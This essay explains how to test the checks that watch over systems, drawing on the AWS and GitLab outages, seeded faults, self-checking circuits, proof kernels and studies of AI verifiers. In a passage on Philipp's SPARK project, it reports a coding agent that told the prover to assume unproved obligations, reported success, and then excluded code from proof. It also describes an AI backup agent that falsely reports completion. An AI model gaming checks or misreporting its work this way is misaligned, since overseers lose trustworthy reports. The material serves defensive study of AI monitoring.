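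Even if the watchdog detected every fault, only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead would raise that share to 49 percent. The team could also follow each alarm with a second, independent check that has the same error rates, and act only if both agree. That would leave about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones, a share of 90 percent, but the two checks together would miss about 10 of the 100 faults instead of 5.

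The same monitor's alarms are much more credible when faults are common. If the backup agent makes a false report on one night in 100, as in the earlier example, about half of the monitor's alarms are real. The team may then get up at night for an alarm it would otherwise leave until morning.

People who receive too many false alarms stop responding to them, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers judged from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started within 1.5 seconds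 of the last possible moment. Starting that late leaves little room for error, but it makes pilots less likely to switch the system off.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A check's verdict can also be correct when it is produced but wrong by the time a system acts on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this caused a major outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of servers.

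A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans that listed which addresses DynamoDB's names should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They worked independently so that the failure of one wouldn't stop the updates. Late on October 19, two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, which was true at the time.
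2. It then ran into unusually long delays, while the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to all of the names.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat the check.
5. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than the one it had just applied, including the old plan that was now in use.

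At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main name in the region no longer had any addresses, and programs that relied on it could not connect. The deletion left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers repaired them by hand and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

The slow Enactor checked the right thing, but only once, at the start. A common way to prevent this error is to make the comparison part of the write, so that the system refuses any plan older than the one it would replace. The deletion needed a similar check that the plan was no longer in use. The backup team's test results can also become outdated. If the restore test passes on Sunday and the team relies on it to delete older backups on Thursday, the disk may have damaged Sunday's file in the meantime.

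A second problem began in the morning, after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS's load balancers spread incoming requests across many servers, and a separate health-check subsystem removes any that fail its checks. The outage had created a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. The health-check subsystem put some of these machines into service before their settings had arrived, so its checks sometimes failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy.

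The check results alternated between failing and healthy, so the subsystem kept removing equipment and putting it back. This extra work overloaded the subsystem and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of equipment out of service. Some customers were left with too little capacity, and their connections failed. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back and resolved the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual machines had recovered.

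AWS's customer support site had a smaller failure of the same kind. Its designers made it bypass the subsystem that supplies account information if that subsystem's responses failed. They had not planned for invalid responses, so when the subsystem returned some, the site locked out legitimate users.

### Limiting what a verdict can remove

After the outage, AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. The reasoning is that if one server in ten fails its check, that server is probably broken, but if all ten fail at once, the checker or something the servers share is a more likely cause than ten separate faults.

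Route 53 overrides its health checks when every server fails them. It treats all the servers as healthy and keeps sending users to them. Users get normal service if the checker was wrong, and they lose nothing if the servers really are down, because there was nowhere else to send them.

Other systems set the limit earlier. Kubernetes, which runs programs on groups of servers, normally moves programs off a server that stops responding. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, a zone counts as unhealthy when 55 percent of its servers are not ready. In groups of up to 50 servers, Kubernetes then stops moving programs by default.

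The right limit on how many servers a health checker can remove depends on how much spare capacity there is. If ten servers each run at 60 percent capacity, six could carry the whole load, so the checker can safely remove up to four. Removing a fifth would push the rest to 120 percent, and they would start to fail as well. But if five servers really are broken, the limit keeps one of them in use, and some users will get errors until an engineer confirms the fault.

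Such a limit is appropriate only where keeping a faulty part in service does less harm than losing capacity. It would be dangerous on a gas burner, where ten alarms at once are a good reason to shut everything down, even if the detector may be at fault. For the backup team, the limit should apply to deletions. The agent might be allowed to delete only one backup a night, however many a check classifies as worthless, and never the most recent one that has passed a full restore.

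## Testing the watchdog

Every response to a bad backup, from a logged warning to a halted deletion, starts with an alarm. If the restore test has stopped running, the team gets no alarm and can't distinguish this from a sound backup. This is a *latent fault*, a fault in the watchdog that stays unnoticed until someone needs the watchdog. To find it sooner, the team has to make the watchdog report even when nothing is wrong.

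### GitLab's empty backup folder

GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss code, lost part of its database after a latent fault of this kind. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an engineer trying to restart the copying of data from the main database server to a standby. The engineer meant to empty the standby's data directory but ran the command on the main server, deleting around 300 gigabytes in a second or two. The engineers had already wiped the standby that evening, so they turned to the backups.

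A scheduled job was supposed to upload a dump of GitLab's database to Amazon's S3 storage every day, but the storage folder was empty. The dump program stopped with an error because it was from version 9.2 of the database software and the database ran on version 9.6. GitLab's installation package chose the version by looking for a file that exists only on database servers. The job ran on a different server, so the package defaulted to the older version.

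GitLab's backup job did try to report its failures by email, unlike the agent that sends "backup completed" whatever happens. But the emails lacked the authentication that GitLab's mail settings called for, so the receiving server rejected them. The staff received no failure emails, just as they would have if the backups had worked.

They had also left disk snapshots off for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were sufficient. In its first account, published the next day, GitLab (2017) counted five backup and replication methods and wrote that none was working reliably or had been set up in the first place. By luck, an engineer had copied the database about six hours earlier for an unrelated test, and the company restored the site from it. Slow disks made the copying alone take around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and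 roughly 700 user accounts.

According to GitLab's postmortem, nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. GitLab then planned to automate restore tests, monitor the backups and assign an owner for data durability. Its handbook now allows at most eight hours for recovery from a full backup, a target the company can confirm only by timing a restore.

### How long a dead watchdog goes unnoticed

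Suppose the backup agent fails silently once a month on average and the restore test fails silently once a year on average, independently of the agent. The team checks the restore test once a year and repairs it immediately if it is broken. The probability that it still works *t* years after a check is *e*⁻ᵗ. Averaged over the year, this is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or 63 percent, so the restore test is broken 37 percent of the time and misses about 4.4 of the agent's 12 failures a year.

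More generally, if a watchdog dies at a rate of *L* and the team tests it at intervals of *T*, the share of time it is dead is

1 − (1 − *e*^(−*LT*)) / (*LT*).

For small values of *LT* this is close to *LT*/2, the approximation used for the pressure switches.

| How often the team tests the watchdog | Share of time it is dead | Unnoticed backup failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 37% | 4.4 |
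| Once a month | 4.1% | 0.49 |
| Once a week | 0.96% | 0.11 |
| Once a day | 0.14% | 0.02 |

With a daily test, the team would expect one unnoticed failure in about 60 years, even though neither the agent nor the restore test is any more reliable.

The calculation assumes that the test detects every fault that can disable the watchdog. Suppose instead that the daily test can't detect one in ten of these faults, and that they last until the team rebuilds the watchdog, every five years. A fault the test can't detect occurs once in ten years on average, so *LT* is 0.5. The watchdog is then disabled about 21 percent of the time and misses about 2.6 failures a year. A team that already tests daily gains much more from making the test cover the remaining faults than from testing every hour.

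If a test finds that the watchdog has stopped working, the team also has to recheck every backup made since the last successful test, because the lack of alarms in that period is not evidence that the backups were sound. With daily tests that means rechecking one backup, but with yearly tests it could mean hundreds, most of which the agent will have deleted.

### An alarm that always fires

One way to test the alarm's route is to send an alarm along it all the time and react when it stops. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, compares measurements with a list of rules and passes any alarms to a companion program, Alertmanager, which sends out the notifications. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes how to test this arrangement from outside:

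1. The team adds a rule whose condition is always true, so its alarm, usually named "Watchdog", never stops.
2. Alertmanager sends this alarm to a service outside the company and repeats it every few minutes.
3. The outside service contacts the team if the alarm fails to arrive on time, allowing for a short delay.

If the alarm repeats every five minutes and the service waits five more before calling, the team learns of a break within about ten minutes. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, a guide for the people who receive that call, lists wrong Alertmanager settings, bad credentials, a wrong address and firewalls as likely causes. Many of these would also stop real alarms. If GitLab had sent a daily email to an outside service the same way it sent its failure notices, the missing emails would have revealed that its mail was being rejected.

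The outside service is essential. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a product that reduces noise by sending the Watchdog alarm to a receiver that discards it. The list of alarms still shows whether it is active, but nobody gets a message when it disappears unless the customer adds another check. Red Hat's automated tests check for gaps in the alarm instead. In one test run of OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running programs on groups of servers, the alarm changed state 51,187 times, and the test reported a possible Prometheus outage.

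An alarm that always fires tests only the components it passes through. Its rule reads no measurements, so it keeps firing even if the restore test stops publishing results or the rule for failed backups contains a typo. It also has a different destination from urgent alarms, so Alertmanager may deliver it correctly to the outside service while sending urgent alarms to a former engineer's phone.

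### Seeded faults along the whole path

A *seeded fault* is a fault that someone introduces on purpose to see whether the watchdog reports it. The backup team might copy last night's backup file, cut it off in the middle of the customer table and put it where the restore test reads its input. The restore test then has to reject the file, the alarm program has to send a message, and the engineer on call has to receive it and find the right instructions. The team records how long each step takes.

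How much this tests depends on where the fault enters the path.

| What the team does | What an alarm on the phone confirms | What could still be broken |
|---|---|---|
| Types a test message into the paging service | The phone number is right and the phone works | Everything before the paging service |
| Changes the restore test's result to "failed" | The alarm rule and the route to the phone work | The restore test itself |
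| Gives the restore test a damaged copy | The restore test can also reject this kind of damage | The step that fetches the real backup |
| Stops the dump program halfway | The path works from the agent to the phone | The response to other kinds of fault |

Interrupting a real dump is the most thorough test, but it leaves the team without a backup until the agent runs again. The team might therefore do this only a few times a year and give the restore test a damaged copy every day.

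Reverting a fix is another easy way to create a seeded fault. Suppose GitLab's engineers have corrected the dump program's version and added an alarm for empty backup folders. They can run the job with the old version, in a separate test folder, and see whether the alarm arrives. If it doesn't, they have fixed the original error but still have no protection against the next one. Programmers can check an automated test written for a bug in the same way, by restoring the faulty code and confirming that the test fails. If it passes, it would not have caught the bug.

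### Checkers that have never rejected anything

A program that checks designs or test results can also have a latent fault, because a checker that approves everything looks normal as long as everything it checks is correct. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) uses deliberately broken models to rule this out. Soni's software runs AI agents that can propose changes to their own rules. Its main safety requirement is that no action takes place without a matching permission from a control program.

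Soni wrote a simplified model of the software and had a checker go through all 291 situations the model could reach. The checker found no violations. Soni then made three broken versions of the model and required the checker to reject each one. In the first, an action could bypass the control program, and the checker found an example in four steps. In the second, an agent could keep acting after a supervisor had stopped it, and the checker found an example in eight steps. In the third, an agent could use the same permission twice, and the checker found an example in five steps.

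These examples are the shortest possible, because the checker examines everything reachable in one step before it moves on to two. The broken models are part of the software's regular tests, so a test would fail if a later change made the checker approve everything. This is one developer's report on his own software. It shows that the checker can reject three kinds of fault, but not that the model matches the real program. To test that match, Soni replays records of the program's actions through the model, which accepted a million artificial legal records and rejected a handmade illegal one.

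In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the programs that grade AI agents in published benchmarks. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to each task and checked whether these could expose three useless graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the official solution. They also removed or altered the graders' checks one at a time and required each change to alter the verdict on at least one solution.

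Screening confirmed defects that ruled out 45 of the original 267 tasks. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Researchers could have used these graders for a long time without noticing the defects, because a score that is too high doesn't trigger an error message.

### Self-checking circuits

Some circuits are designed so that normal operation also tests them. An error detector without this property might put 0 on a wire when it finds no error and 1 when it does. If that wire gets stuck at 0, the detector can no longer signal an error, and normal operation never reveals the fault.

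A *two-rail* circuit avoids this by using a pair of wires for each signal, which must always carry opposite values. The pairs 01 and 10 are valid, while 00 and 11 indicate an error. Suppose a checker receives two pairs, (*a*₀, *a*₁) and (*b*₀, *b*₁), and combines them into one output pair:

```
z0 = (a0 AND b0) OR (a1 AND b1)
z1 = (a0 AND b1) OR (a1 AND b0)
```

| Input pair *a* | Input pair *b* | Normal output | Output if *z*₀ is stuck at 1 |
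|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 11, an error |
| 10 | 01 | 01 | 11, an error |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If either input pair is invalid, so is the output. For example, inputs of 11 and 01 give 11. With valid inputs, the output keeps changing between 10 and 01, so a stuck wire soon produces an invalid pair.

Engineers call such a circuit *totally self-checking* if it has two properties for every fault on a stated list:

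- It is *self-testing* if at least one normal input makes the fault produce an invalid output.
- It is *fault-secure* if the fault never turns a correct output into a valid but wrong one. For every normal input, the output is either correct or visibly invalid.

The two-rail checker has both properties when any single wire or gate gets stuck. The two outputs share no gates, so one stuck gate can change only one of them, which makes the pair invalid. If a shared input wire gets stuck, the input pair becomes invalid as soon as that wire should change, which makes the output pair invalid too.

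Both properties hold only for the faults on the list, and self-testing also depends on which inputs occur in practice. If the gate for "*a*₁ AND *b*₁" gets stuck at 0, the fault shows only when the inputs are 01 and 01. If the machine never produces that combination, the fault stays undetected, and a second fault may combine with it to produce a wrong output that looks valid. Designers therefore assume that all the normal inputs will occur before a second fault does.

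The backup team can borrow this idea. Each morning, it gives the restore test two unlabeled files in random order, last night's backup and a deliberately damaged copy. Normally, the backup passes and the damaged copy fails. If both pass, the restore test has stopped detecting this kind of damage. If both fail, either the backup is bad or the restore test rejects everything. Swapped or missing results also mean something is wrong. Testing both files takes about twice as long as a single restore, unless the team uses a smaller file for the damaged copy.

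### Planting faults for AI verifiers

Researchers now test AI verifiers with matched pairs of this kind. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) altered recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent to create 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. Each pair had a faulty version and a clean control. Among other changes, the researchers removed a successful action from the record, added a claim about something the agent had never done, deleted a value that a tool had reported saving, and inserted a message the user had not asked the agent to send.

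The researchers tested their own verifier, Sauron, against four others, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In Sauron, one part gathers evidence and proposes claims, and another checks each claim against its source. Only confirmed claims can support a verdict. Three of the other verifiers, Gandalf, Archipelago and Autorubric, normally don't see the record of the agent's actions. The researchers also tested versions of Gandalf and Autorubric that received the full record.

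| Verifier | Evidence besides the agent's final response | Faults detected | False alarms on clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and action record | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the record | Action record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the record | Final state and action record | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files and action record | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
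| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 58% | 50% |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% |

Testing a watchdog on clean runs, as controls, matters as much as testing it on faulty ones. Without the controls, Autorubric would appear to catch half of all faults, but it raised alarms more often on clean runs than on faulty ones. Even when given the action record, it did badly when a stored value disagreed with the agent's report, because it could not read the stored value.

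Seeded faults also revealed a weakness in Gandalf that hadn't shown up in ordinary work. On 2,586 requirements from 100 unaltered runs, Gandalf scored nearly as well as Sauron, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.96. F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed failures and false alarms. But many of the seeded faults were visible only in the action record, which Gandalf doesn't normally receive. Access to the record seems to matter more than Sauron's double-checking of claims. In a smaller test, removing that access lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, while switching off the double-checking lowered it by only 0.03.

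The 97 percent is probably higher than Sauron would achieve in everyday use. Sanayei and colleagues designed both the verifier and the faults, and all the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one kind of work. For each fault, they also gave the verifier a specific statement to check, such as a claim that a certain action had succeeded, but a team that monitors an agent usually doesn't know which statement to check.

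A harder test used 148 recorded runs in which annotators had marked 841 real errors. For each run, Sauron had to identify which of 21 kinds of error had occurred and where. With the same model, it found on average 73 percent of the marked locations in general assistant tasks and 43 percent in software tasks. It got both the location and the kind of error right in 44 percent of cases in assistant tasks and 10 percent in software tasks. It still did better than the two verifiers it was compared with. These figures measure something different from the 97 percent, and Sauron had no access to the final state in these runs. But they give a better idea of how well it finds errors nobody has pointed out.

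### Verifiers that pass their own tests

An AI agent can also write a verifier and test it, but its claim that the verifier works is another self-report. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write programs that accept every correct solution to a task and reject every wrong one. The models could test their programs on solutions they wrote themselves. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks.

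The programs rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of the wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with 94.6 percent of wrong solutions rejected and 67.4 percent of correct ones accepted. For the nine models with detailed records, at least 87.9 percent of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. A team that tested such a program only on damaged backups would think it was perfect, because it would detect any seeded fault.

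Yin and colleagues examined 16 of the faulty programs to find out why the agents' own tests had not revealed the problem. In eight cases, the agent had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed, which Yin and colleagues call *confirmatory self-testing*. One agent's program checked repairs to Django, a set of tools for building websites. The program wrongly rejected changes to certain files, but the agent's test solution changed a different file, so the program passed. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent's test solutions relied on the same mistaken assumption as its program.

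In the other eight cases, the agent never got its program to accept a correct solution. One of these programs checked how an assistant handled a bank customer's request. Its list of permitted actions omitted a harmless lookup, so the program rejected all nine correct solutions that used the lookup. The agent's own test solution didn't include the lookup and failed anyway, because the agent had used up its allowance for running tests. The agent admitted that its testing was incomplete but submitted the program. The researchers chose these 16 programs to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

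The backup team can fix this by testing its watchdog on sound backups that differ in ways the task allows. It might use one from the night the shop added a new table, one from a public holiday with no orders, and one made with a newer version of the dump program. Someone who didn't write the restore test should choose the backups.

### Faults that nobody thought of

Seeded faults have a similar weakness, because people tend to seed the faults they already know about and then improve the watchdog until it catches them. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how misleading the results can become by examining the checks that decide when an agent has finished each task in their own published catalogue. They found 47 checks that could pass anything, although all had been reviewed. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in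 the style of those on its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports.

After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately broken results. The checks accepted none, which is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to 1.8 percent. When the researchers broke the results in a new way, without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3 percent. The first test used faults that had also guided the repairs, so it showed that the repairs worked but not how the checks would handle other kinds of faults. The restore test in the earlier example likewise did far better on the team's random damage than on the agent's own mistakes.

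A team can reduce this bias by keeping some seeded faults secret from the people who improve the watchdog. Past incidents, including those at other companies, are a good source of faults the team would not have thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues also had five AI models invent faults, showing them the purpose of each task but not the check. These measures widen the range of faults, but the detection rate still applies only to the kinds of fault the team has tried.

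### Tests that do harm

A test can disable the protection it is meant to check. Two days before the accident at Three Mile Island, workers closed two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators for a routine pump test. The valves were closed when the accident began, and the operators didn't notice for eight minutes. The President's Commission could not establish why they were closed, but one of the explanations it considered most likely was that nobody had reopened them after the test. The backup team runs a similar risk if it stops the dump program or turns off the alarm for a test and forgets to turn it back on. The script that runs the test should undo its own changes, and a separate timer should raise an alarm if the script hasn't done so within an hour.

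Precautions can also make a test less realistic. When GitLab copied its database to a test environment, it removed the customers' webhooks, which are automatic messages to other programs, so that the copy would not send any by accident. After the outage, that copy was the best one available, so the engineers had to recover the webhooks separately. A restore test on such a copy would have passed even though the webhooks were missing.

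Labeling a test alarm "TEST" lets the engineer go back to sleep, but the alarm program may treat labeled alarms differently, in which case the test no longer follows the path of a real alarm. If someone leaves the label on after the test, the engineer may ignore a real failure.

Even without such mistakes, frequent tests can teach people to ignore alarms. If the backup fails once a month and the team sends a seeded alarm to the engineer's phone every day, about 97 percent of the alarms in a year are tests. A program can receive the daily alarms instead, confirm that each arrives on time and alert the engineer only when one is missing. If the team also sends a seeded fault through to the phone every three months, four of the year's 16 calls are tests. However, a wrong phone number may go unnoticed for up to three months. A daily text message that needs no reply would shorten that gap only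 if the engineer noticed when one didn't arrive.

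## Where the chain of verifiers can stop

The script that gives the restore test a damaged copy every morning can fail too. If it stops running, yesterday's correct result may stay on the screen. The team could have a second script watch for that, but the second script would also need a check, and so would the outside service that waits for the daily alarm. This is the *regress* of verification, in which every verifier can fail and so seems to need another.

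Adding levels helps at first. Suppose each new level can catch bad backups that all the levels below it missed, but every level is blind to the same share *c* of faults, perhaps because they all use the same list of databases. Each level independently misses a share *m* of the remaining faults. A fault then gets past *k* levels if it belongs to the blind share or if every level happens to miss it, so the share of faults that no level catches is

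*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ.

Let *c* be 2 percent and *m* 10 percent, and suppose again that the agent makes a false report on one night in 100.

| Levels | Share of faults missed | Time between unnoticed bad backups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 3.0% | 9 years |
| 3 | 2.1% | 13 years |
| Any number | Never below 2% | Never more than 14 years |

The third level catches a bad backup that the first two missed about once in 31 years. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of nights, the team investigates about 110 false alarms for each such catch. Giving one level its own list of databases may help much more. If that halves *c* to 1 percent, two levels miss 1.99 percent of faults, which is less than any number of levels could achieve with *c* at 2 percent.

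Real checks overlap in more complicated ways, and a team rarely knows *c*. But as long as some faults are invisible to every level, adding more levels of the same kind can't bring the miss rate to zero. The team eventually has to stop adding verifiers and rely on an assumption, so it should know what that assumption is.

### Units that test each other

A chain that closes into a loop has no last verifier. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1967) studies systems whose units test one another, such as the processors in a large computer. In its model, a working unit always judges correctly whether the unit it tests is working, while a faulty unit may report anything. *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* (Ahlswede and Aydinian) explains that a system is *t-diagnosable* if the test results always identify the faulty units whenever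 there are at most *t* of them.

Identifying the faulty units from their tests of one another takes at least 2*t* + 1 units when up to *t* may be faulty, so that the working units always outnumber the faulty ones. Suppose there are only four units, and up to two may be faulty. If P and Q pass each other and fail R and S, while R and S pass each other and fail P and Q, either pair could be the faulty one, and no analysis of the results can show which.

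Each unit also needs at least *t* testers. If X has only one tester and that tester is faulty, its verdict on X is worthless. X may be the second faulty unit or it may be working, and if X's own reports happen to be correct, the test results are the same in both cases.

Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the necessary conditions from 1967 are also sufficient if no two units test each other. Five units in a ring satisfy them for *t* = 2 if each unit tests the next two. In this example A and B are faulty, but the person reading the results doesn't know that:

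| Tester | Next unit | Unit after that |
|---|---|---|
| A | B passes | C fails |
| B | C fails | D fails |
| C | D passes | E passes |
| D | E passes | A fails |
| E | A fails | B fails |

If A were working, C would be faulty because A failed it, and D and E would be faulty because they failed A. That makes three faulty units, but the model allows at most two, so A must be faulty. If B were working, C and D would be faulty because B failed them, and E would be faulty because it failed B. That is also three, so B must be faulty. Since A and B are both faulty, C, D and E must be working.

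The reader didn't have to trust any particular unit, only that no more than two were faulty. If C is also faulty, the method can blame the wrong units. For example, A, B and C might pass one another and fail D and E, while D and E correctly fail A and B. The only explanation with at most two faults is then that D and E are faulty, although they are the only units working.

A common-cause failure can easily break that limit. Five copies of the restore test on five machines would form such a ring, but one bad update could disable all of them. The model also assumes that a test can determine whether a unit is faulty, but few tests of real software are that complete. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) mentions later work that drops part of this assumption and lets working units make mistakes. Mutual testing therefore works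 better for hardware faults, which mostly affect one unit at a time, than for design errors that every unit shares.

### A small program that checks proofs

Another way to end the chain is to make the last verifier small enough for people to examine completely. A program that checks a mathematical proof can be much simpler than one that finds it, if the proof is in a formal language where every step follows a fixed rule. In proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean, a small part called the *kernel* checks each step. The person, search program or AI model that finds the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any step that breaks a rule.

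Programmers can prove that software meets its specification for every possible input. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8, write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The tool GNATprove broke the claims about the code into small statements, called proof obligations, and passed them to automatic solvers. It proved 49,280 obligations for about 78,000 lines of code.

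A small kernel checked only a few of these proofs. The automatic solvers are large programs that people have to trust as they are. When the solvers failed on two kinds of statement, one of them about rearranging bits in an encryption routine, the agent wrote proofs in Isabelle, whose kernel checked every step. For most modules, the proofs showed only that the program wouldn't have run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, not that it calculated the right result.

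The agent also bypassed the prover. When it couldn't prove some obligations for an encryption module, it added instructions telling GNATprove to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it. Later the agent excluded code from proof in many places, using a setting that Philipp couldn't ban because the network code needed it. An agent that can change what has to be proved doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the kernel, so someone also has to check what the agent asked the prover to prove.

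Other defects survived even though the agent hadn't evaded anything. In the code for one encryption scheme, a routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest setting. The code passed every proof, and its output matched the published examples for that setting. Only the published examples for the larger settings revealed the error.

In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula that produces the encryption keys. Again all the proofs passed, because nobody had stated the correct formula as something to prove. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people had written, also succeeded because it didn't depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If both ends had run the agent's program, they would presumably have produced the same wrong keys, and the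 message would have gone through.

According to Philipp, the proofs still assume that the specification matches the published standard, that the compiler translates the code correctly, and that the tools, test examples and unproved network code are sound. The proofs don't cover attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a calculation takes, so separate tools test for those.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a much harsher criticism in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton object that readers must still trust the model's reasoning, the translation of the problem into Lean, the Lean compiler and the kernel. They are wrong to include the model's reasoning, because it doesn't matter how the model found the proof if the kernel works and the formal statement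 is right. The rest of their list is similar to Philipp's.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the problem of translation with Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces. In a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler thought the result was 2 for all such shapes, but for a picture frame it is 0. A kernel could correctly verify the formula for one definition of a solid shape, but it would have no way to detect that a reader was applying the formula to another.

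DeMillo and Lipton also report that the kernel itself has failed. They say that people and AI tools found a series of flaws in Lean in 2026, and that the kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about number sequences. Nanoda, a separately developed checker, also missed the errors because it had the same blind spots. DeMillo and Lipton take this account from other writers and use it in a polemic against automated proof, so it is better evidence that kernels can fail than of how often they fail.

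Kernel flaws are serious because one false statement in a library of proofs can make it possible to prove anything. But once the developers fix a flaw, everyone can recheck their old proofs with the new kernel. Each project writes its own specification, so errors in specifications have to be fixed project by project. For most teams that use a mature proof assistant, a wrong specification is therefore probably the greater danger.

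### A second compiler of separate origin

Reading a kernel's source code doesn't reveal what its compiler did with it. Compilers translate source code into the machine code that actually runs, and in 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how an attacker could exploit this by making two hidden additions to a compiler. One inserted a secret way to log in whenever the compiler compiled the login program. The other inserted both additions whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. The attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and every later version would still contain them. DeMillo and Lipton apply the same reasoning to Lean, whose kernel also depends on a compiler and an operating system.

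David A. Wheeler later developed a check for this attack, called *diverse double-compiling*. It tests a suspect compiler, A, with the help of a second compiler, T, of separate origin:

1. T compiles the source code of A. The result, A1, should behave as the source code describes, but its machine code differs from A's because T translates programs in its own way.
2. A1 compiles the same source code again and produces A2.
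3. A program compares A2 with A, bit by bit.

Suppose A originally came from compiling its own source code with itself. If A has no hidden additions, then A and A1 are two versions of the same translator. They should produce identical machine code from the same source code, so A2 should match A. If A does contain Thompson's additions, A2 won't contain them, so it won't match A.

The comparison requires the second compilation because even two untampered compilers nearly always produce different machine code from the same source, so comparing A with A1 would prove nothing.

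T can be slow, old or even buggy, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden additions as A. To pass the test, an attacker therefore has to compromise both compilers in matching ways. This becomes very difficult if the developers can choose T from many compilers, including old ones.

The compilation also has to give the same result every time. If the compiler writes the current time into its output, A2 will differ from A even if nobody has tampered with A. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source openly contains a back door, A and A2 will both contain it, so someone still has to read the source.

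Separate origin protects better against a deliberate attack than against ordinary mistakes, because an attacker has to coordinate changes to two compilers, while two programmers can independently misunderstand the same problem. If DeMillo and Lipton's account is right, Lean and Nanoda had roughly this kind of shared misunderstanding.

### A monitor that may be perfect

If the last monitor is simple enough, it may contain no dangerous faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much protection this possibility provides. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut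 down. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor *perfect* if it will never fail in a dangerous way, however long it runs. They leave broken hardware aside and consider only faults in the design. Let *p*A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the monitor is perfect, the two can't fail together. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the main system does. Then

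P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails and monitor is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B.

The probability that the main system fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because once both are known, a failure of the main system doesn't affect the monitor's probability of imperfection. The monitor's design either contains a dangerous fault or it doesn't, regardless of the input. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs is unreliable because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

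Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and an ordinary monitor fails on one in 100. The monitor could fail every time the main system does, so both might fail together on as many as one demand in 1,000. Suppose instead that the monitor has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. The two can then fail together only if the monitor is imperfect, and even then on at most one demand in 1,000. Their average rate of joint failure is therefore at most one in 100,000, a limit 100 times lower than with the ordinary monitor.

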